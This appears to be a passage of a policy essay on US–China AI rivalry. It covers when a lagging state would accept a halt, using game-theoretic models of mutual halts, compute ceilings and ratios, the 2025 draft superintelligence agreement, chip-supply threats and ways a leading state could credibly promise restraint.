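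Rendall and colleagues don't rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, with its chip plants, could also turn into war more easily if both countries were racing to develop AI. Leaders who were already close to fighting over the island might see attacks on AI as a smaller additional step.

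Leaders' doubts about how powerful AI could become are also less likely to prevent escalation than they once were. By November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal was warning of an intelligence explosion, and Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence. But a government can take the dangers of AI seriously without expecting its rival to gain a decisive lead. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expect gradual competition and think using AI matters as much as having the best model.

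Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If so, the leader might be more likely to start a war than the lagging state is. This could be because a state that already has advanced AI knows what it is fighting for and may be better able to limit the damage from retaliation.

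### Can trade barriers take the place of war?

Economic conflict can also prevent something worse. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, ask why countries keep trade barriers that make both sides poorer. In their model, a rising state and a declining state divide the benefits of a shared market every year. The declining state can fight at any time, and "war" can mean an embargo, sanctions or very high tariffs as well as a military attack. The declining state's chance of winning falls after the first year, so it has the usual reason to fight early.

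The new element is a trade barrier that shrinks the market. The rising state can remove the barrier at any time but can't restore it. If the states fight before then, the barrier stays forever.

The earlier example of the yearly prize, with the same odds and costs, shows how a barrier can keep the peace. Without one, the declining state fights, because fighting is worth 4 to it and peace is worth at most 1.9.

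Suppose a barrier cuts the market's value to 0.4 a year, or 4 in total. Fighting is then worth only 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. Peace is worth up to 1.3, with at most 0.4 from the first year and 0.9 from later years, after the rising state has removed the barrier. The declining state keeps the peace because it would gain too little by fighting. The rising state accepts a poor first year in return for a strong position in a much larger market afterwards.

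The barrier prevents fighting only if it shrinks the market enough. In this example, a barrier that left half of the market's value would make fighting worth 1.5 and peace at most 1.4, so the states would still fight. The rising state must also prefer a year behind the barrier to removing it immediately and fighting over the full market.

Liu and Wen apply the model to the United States and China. They argue that tariffs and other barriers helped keep relations calm until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Trade then grew enormously and power shifted towards China faster than expected, until the United States started a trade war in 2018. This fits their model, but a single case can't show that the barriers had kept relations calm, and American politics could explain the timing of the trade war just as well. They also thought the pandemic's disruption of trade might ease the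 conflict, though perhaps only for a while. The United States has since tightened its controls on chips.

These controls match the model only partly. If the United States is winning the race, it is the rising state and China is the declining one, so the rising state controls the barrier, as in the model. But the model's barrier doesn't affect the balance of power, whereas chip controls are meant to change it. They slow China's AI development, which enlarges the shift in power that could make China want to act early. They also don't make dominance in AI less valuable. And the declining state in the model can expect open trade if it stays peaceful, while Amodei's plan would keep the chip controls even if China cooperated.

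Political scientist Peter Schram's concept of "hassling", which Liu and Wen contrast with their own model, is a closer match. A declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise, and if this works well enough, it no longer needs a war. American officials who fear that China will catch up may see chip controls this way, and China could see economic retaliation or limited sabotage against American AI similarly. Limited escalation might then replace a larger war instead of leading to one, as MAIM's proponents also hope. For that to happen, both governments would have to accept some harm without striking back harder.

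### How a demand could itself trigger escalation

A leading state that demands a halt may make its rival more willing to escalate. If political leaders' disbelief in superintelligence helps to keep the peace, a threat to use force over AI could end that disbelief. Chinese officials who had thought of AI as an ordinary industry would learn that Washington considered it worth a war. The demand would also suggest that American intelligence agencies knew something about the technology that China didn't.

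The lagging state would also judge the leader's aims by the terms of the demand. A government that wants only to prevent a catastrophe should be willing to stop its own dangerous projects. If the leader demands a halt but keeps building, its rival may conclude that it wants dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. A lagging state that took this view would regard sabotaging the leader's project as self-defence. A demand for a mutual halt would be less alarming, because the halt would also slow the project that the lagging state fears.

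The lagging state might also hide its AI work or spread it over more sites. Even if it did this only to protect itself from attack, the leader would see less of what it was doing and might suspect a secret project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and other shocks. In the long run this could make sabotage pointless, but while the work was under way, a lagging state might think it was losing its last chance to interfere.

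A deadline creates the same pressure more directly. In the earlier example, the lagging state preferred to wait as long as sabotage would still have a better than even chance of success a year later. If the leader announces that it will attack in three months unless its rival shuts down its data centres, the lagging state can no longer wait a year. By then it may have lost the people and equipment it needs for sabotage, or the leader may have prepared its defences. It has to decide on sabotage before it knows whether the danger from the leader's AI is real. Japan faced a similar deadline in 1941 because its oil reserves were shrinking.

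If the leader tried to avoid this by leaving the date open, the lagging state could keep the talks going for months while it trained its next model. The leader would then have to either set a deadline after all or let the demand lapse.

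## What terms could a lagging state accept?

If advanced AI endangers the countries that build it, a lagging state might want a halt for its own sake. This is the strongest objection to the claim that it would refuse. Unlike the kingdom, which got nothing in return for its fort, a state that stops building something that could destroy it becomes safer, at least if its rival stops too.

### Two models of a mutual halt

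*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing for superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two assumptions behind American calls to race are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

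The paper illustrates the choice with a game. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two numbers, but its argument works only in this order.) Each state therefore prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

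If r is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is better when r is above one ninth, so a state needs very little trust in its rival. This result depends on the large payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, r would have to be above one half.

*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, the United States should build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would make it rational for the United States not to build.

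A lagging state has even more to gain from a mutual halt under these assumptions. Suppose it expects an 80% chance that the leader wins the race, and a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it wins instead. Racing then has an 82% chance of ending in disaster. A mutual halt is better unless the leader is more than 82% likely to break it. But a one-sided halt makes the leader's victory almost certain.

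Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the danger in more detail. Each state either races or halts to make its AI safe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A catastrophe costs both states C. The model sets the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero if the winner halted for safety first. Racing makes a state more likely to win against a rival that has halted.

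In this model, a lagging state will join the leader in halting if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

Here P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the model gives these thresholds:

| Lagging state's chance of winning if both make the same choice | It halts if the leader halts when C is above | It halts even if the leader races when C is above | The leader halts if the lagging state halts when C is above |
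|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 14.8 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 18.5 | any value |

An evenly matched state will thus join a mutual halt if the harm from a catastrophe, compared with losing safely, is more than 1.6 times the benefit of winning. A state that is far behind will join only if it fears catastrophe much more, because it gains most from racing while the leader stands still. If its chance of winning on equal terms is 20%, racing alone could raise it to 53%. Greater uncertainty makes a halt easier to accept. If σ is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.8 for an evenly matched state and 2.5 for one that is far behind.

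In this model, a lagging state that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction would set C at zero and never halt. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the two outcomes as equally bad and still favours a halt, because in its account a mutual halt means that nobody builds superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still wins after the halt, probably the leader. A lagging state might therefore accept a halt that could last for decades but reject a short safety pause after which it expects to lose.

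### Can the halt change later bargaining power?

A mutual halt doesn't change the balance of power in either model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a state that catches its rival cheating starts racing again and gets the same payoff as if it had never stopped. Roussel and colleagues give each state the same chance of winning whether both halt or both race. Halting alone cuts a lagging state's chance of winning from 20% to about 5% in their model, but the game ends once somebody wins, so nobody makes a second demand. They leave a version with sequential moves to future work.

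The yearly-prize example can include both the danger from AI and later bargaining. Suppose that unless both states halt, there is a chance x that AI destroys everything they have. Refusing is then worth 5 × (1 − x) to the lagging state. If a war would reduce its payoff by 1, a mutual halt that leaves the leader with a 50% chance of winning a war is worth at most 4.6, so the lagging state could accept it once x is above 8%. If the halt somehow raised the leader's chance of winning to 60%, x would have to be above 26%, and at 80%, above 62%. These thresholds would halve if a catastrophe were worth −5 to the lagging state instead of 0.

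This doesn't help a leader that demands a one-sided halt. The leader would keep building, so most of the danger would remain whether the lagging state complied or not. The leader might build more carefully without a competitor, but the lagging state would have to trust it to do so.

The danger can therefore justify a mutual halt even if the halt shifts power a little. How large a shift it can justify depends on how serious governments believe the danger is. Much of Roussel and colleagues' evidence of growing concern comes from American polls, open letters and Western governments. Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI, but without calling for slower development.

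### How do different terms change the answer?

The leader can change the lagging state's decision by reducing the power that state would lose by complying, compensating it for that loss, or limiting the harm it would suffer from a broken promise. Each option also requires something of the leader.

| Term | Effect on the later balance of power | What the leader gives up | What the lagging state gives up |
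|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided halt | The leader's advantage grows | Nothing | Progress and later bargaining power |
| Mutual halt | The gap stays roughly the same | Progress, and the larger lead it could have had | Progress, and the chance to catch up |
| Equal ceilings | The gap closes if the lagging state can reach the ceiling | Its lead | The chance to overtake |
| Frozen ratio | The leader stays ahead by the same factor | The chance to widen its lead | The chance to draw level |
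| Small, reversible steps | Little change at each step | A little progress at a time | A little progress at a time |
| Chips or market access as compensation | Offsets some of the power the lagging state loses | Some of its advantage in compute, or protection for its own firms | Progress, and perhaps some independence from foreign suppliers |
| Right to resume | Limits how long one side can gain by cheating | The power to hold its rival to a deal it has broken itself | Whatever time it loses before it discovers cheating |

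Equal ceilings and a frozen ratio lead to very different results, though both sound fair. Suppose the leader has 90 units of research compute and the lagging state has 10. A frozen ratio would preserve the leader's nine-to-one advantage. An equal ceiling of 10 would make the leader idle 80 units at once. An equal ceiling of 90 would only stop the leader from growing, and the lagging state could catch up if it could make or buy enough chips.

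Freezing the ratio would leave the leader with nine times as much compute as the lagging state. If both doubled their compute every year, the lagging state would reach any given level a little over three years after the leader. This delay could be harmless if AI changes the balance of power gradually, but if there is a decisive threshold, the leader would cross it first. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a similar approach to exports, in which Washington would aim for a fixed, favourable advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one, and tie the quality of the chips it sells China to the performance of China's own.

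States have accepted unequal ratios before. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan signed in 1922 but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A frozen ratio can last for a while, especially if the weaker state would fall further behind in an open race, but it gives that state a permanent grievance.

Small steps reduce the damage from misplaced trust. If both states halt for a month at a time and check each other before renewing, a state that cheats gains about a month, instead of the year it could gain during a year-long halt without checks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests even smaller first steps, such as agreeing on a way to define urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research. These would be easy to accept because they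 would barely affect power, but they wouldn't slow AI much.

A state may also dislike where the steps lead. The Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing where its author mentioned how long Washington and Moscow took to start working together on nuclear risks during the Cold War. A Chinese counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets. One remark is weak evidence of Chinese policy, and arms control didn't bring down the Soviet Union. But the remark suggests that a Chinese listener can see an American example of successful cooperation as the defeat of an American rival.

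Compensation works best if it restores the kind of strength the lagging state gives up. Chips could do this, because they would help its economy and armed forces use existing models while it trained no new ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this agreement, a country could get easier access to advanced chips once others had verified its assurances about how it would use them.

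China may not value an offer of foreign chips as highly as its shortage of compute suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Beijing was determined to build its own AI supply chain and had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. Chinese companies were still keen to buy foreign chips, and AI Frontiers reported that they had ordered more than two million Nvidia H200s. The companies want computing power now, while the government also worries about depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

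Chips delivered at the start are worth more to the lagging state than a promise of yearly sales, because the leader can stop future sales once the lagging state has complied but can't easily take back chips already in Chinese data centres. Market access is even easier to withdraw and does less to replace lost power. But a leader that hands over everything at the start risks the lagging state keeping the chips and breaking the deal.

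A right to resume has no downside while both sides comply, and it would probably exist in practice even if the treaty didn't mention it. It prevents a cheat from gaining indefinitely but can't restore the time the other state has lost. If the leader secretly worked for three months before the lagging state noticed, the agreement could require the leader to stay halted for another three months while the lagging state caught up. But a leader willing to cheat might ignore this rule too.

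### The November 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a mutual halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could develop it safely. People could continue to use existing AI in the meantime.

The draft limits how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer may use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that a developer could not legally repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

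States would keep their chips but would have to place every group with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second in a format commonly used for training. If developers can use half of that, 16 H100s would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. All of Horinger's chips working together would reach the upper limit in about seven hours.

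The draft also restricts research on better AI algorithms, because each year developers have needed only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same level of ability. If that continued for five years, a training run at the upper limit would match one that takes about 240 times as many operations today. The limit would then allow models far more capable than its drafters intended. A single breakthrough could weaken the limit even faster. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2.

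The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and each could check the other's compliance. They would try to bring in every other country with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and with sanctions if necessary. Both have reason to want this, since the drafters think a halt by the two countries alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. An equal seat would also address the complaint in Chinese state media that Americans want to govern AI without China.

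The drafters acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The United States would also miss out on the benefits of better models, impose losses on its companies and investors, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. China would face many of the same drawbacks and abandon its attempt to catch up. Because the limits are the same for both countries, the agreement would change their bargaining power much less than a one-sided halt would.

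It wouldn't make the two countries equal, though. The United States would still have most of the chips, as well as models trained before the halt with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and China couldn't legally train new ones to match them. The drafters admit that a state that openly left the agreement could resume large-scale training quickly, and the United States could do so fastest. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about three weeks on a million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has, but about nine months at Horinger. Destroying the chips and the factories would remove much of this advantage, and the drafters say rebuilding might then take a country a decade or more. But they let states keep their chips so that people could go on using AI.

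The two governments wouldn't have to accept all of this at once. The draft starts with measures to build confidence and transparency, and adds limits as political support grows, until the full limits are in place. Arms control has usually developed this way, but the order could put China at a disadvantage. If the early measures revealed how few chips it had and where it kept them, China would have made a large part of its concessions before the United States had slowed down. The Soviet Union made a similar objection to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The United States could offset this by slowing some of its largest training runs in the first stage.

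### Would a threat to China's chip supply help?

The United States and China may not want a deal on the pace of AI development enough to sign one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to seek a mutual deal and to be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting China's chip supply, to get one.

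In the yearly-prize example, it makes sense to combine a threat with an offer of a mutual halt, because a threat too weak to win a one-sided halt might still win a mutual one. Without any threat, refusing is worth 5 to the lagging state, a mutual halt up to 4.6, and a one-sided halt up to 1.9. Lowering the value of refusing by a little over 0.4 could therefore be enough for a mutual halt, while a one-sided halt would require lowering it by more than 3.1. For example, a 50% chance of throttling that would lose the lagging state 1 lowers the value of refusing by 0.5, which could be enough for a mutual halt.

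A threat to throttle is also more credible than a threat of war, because the leader risks much less by carrying it out. Throttling could still have a large effect. In the model of AI research described earlier, a laboratory that lost half its research compute would be more than six months further behind after two years.

Whether the threat to withhold chips recreates the commitment problem depends on what happens after China agrees to halt. The United States could restrict China's chip supply again, perhaps to demand more intrusive inspections. A mutual halt doesn't make the United States much stronger, so this second threat should be no more powerful than the first, unless the deal had encouraged Chinese companies to rely on American chips. Offering chips as compensation therefore works poorly alongside a threat to withhold them, unless China gets enough chips at the start or can keep building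 its own industry.

China could also see throttling as the start of an attempt to hold it down permanently. The American oil embargo of 1941 gave Japan a reason to act before its reserves ran out. China makes its own chips, so it would have much more time, but a sudden cut could still strengthen officials who want to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues think China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if it comes to see AI as a race. A threat over chips might lead it to see AI that way.

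Beijing can also make threats. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) says that China's controls on rare earth exports alarmed the Trump administration and led it to seek a détente over technology. If each country can hurt the other's industry, a throttling threat might lead to talks, but it could also start a round of retaliation that neither side wants to be the first to end.

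Washington's threat to withhold AI chips is harder to believe because its record suggests it might sell them anyway. In July 2026, Bloomfield and Gordon wrote in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that key technology was leaking to China and that Trump was far more open than Joe Biden had been to selling China leading AI chips. The government tightened its restrictions in November, but on 2 December Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, still described American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and considered a middle path more likely than either.

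Some Americans doubt that China would keep any deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety, and recommends combining talks with maximum pressure. Pressure can get a government to sign, but one that signs only to end the pressure has a strong incentive to cheat. The deal would then need more intrusive inspections, which are hard for a lagging state to accept.

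Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the United States would give up the chance to widen its lead and, if its assurance to China was genuine, the freedom to hold back China's AI development again. China would give up the chance to catch up and would have to concede under pressure. Accepting would be less humiliating for China if the United States offered the same deal before making the threat.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

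A leader that won't halt could try to convince its rival that it won't misuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The commitment is meant to keep a rival from attacking first, but a lagging state would need much the same promise before agreeing to a halt that left it weaker.

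A lagging state has two reasons to doubt a leading state's promises. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, so it might not make that country keep its word. The leading state's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and because great power may tempt the existing ones.

Many ordinary ways of showing good faith therefore work badly. If the United States spent a lot of money to show that it was peaceful, a rival would learn little, because an aggressive government would spend the money too. It would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack before it could dominate everyone. A public promise is a little better, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant country might not need a good reputation.

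Patell and Guest prefer losses that the United States would recover, or avoid, by keeping its promise. It could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would have to move a very large amount of compute, because if it had nine times as much as China and moved two thirds of it abroad, it would still have three times as much as China after losing everything it had moved. It might also recover the chips by force, although it would have to attack the host and China at the same time.

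The strongest assurance would make American aggression impossible. Engineers might build AI systems that refuse to help with it, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, which could require tracking much of the country's compute. In the meantime, Patell and Guest suggest more modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force and covert action. Several of these measures together might reassure a rival, though none would on its own.

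Each measure limits the leader's freedom of action, and storing chips abroad would also put its compute at risk. But none requires the leader to give up its technical lead, so a lagging state would have to accept being weaker and rely on the leader's restraint.

Patell and Guest find that reassuring a rival is hardest when everyone knows that the United States alone will gain powerful new capabilities. It is easier while the rival still doubts that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to threaten others. A rival that expects to catch up needs US assurances to hold only until it does. The leader therefore has the best chance of reassuring its rival early, while the rival is still unsure how large the lead will become.
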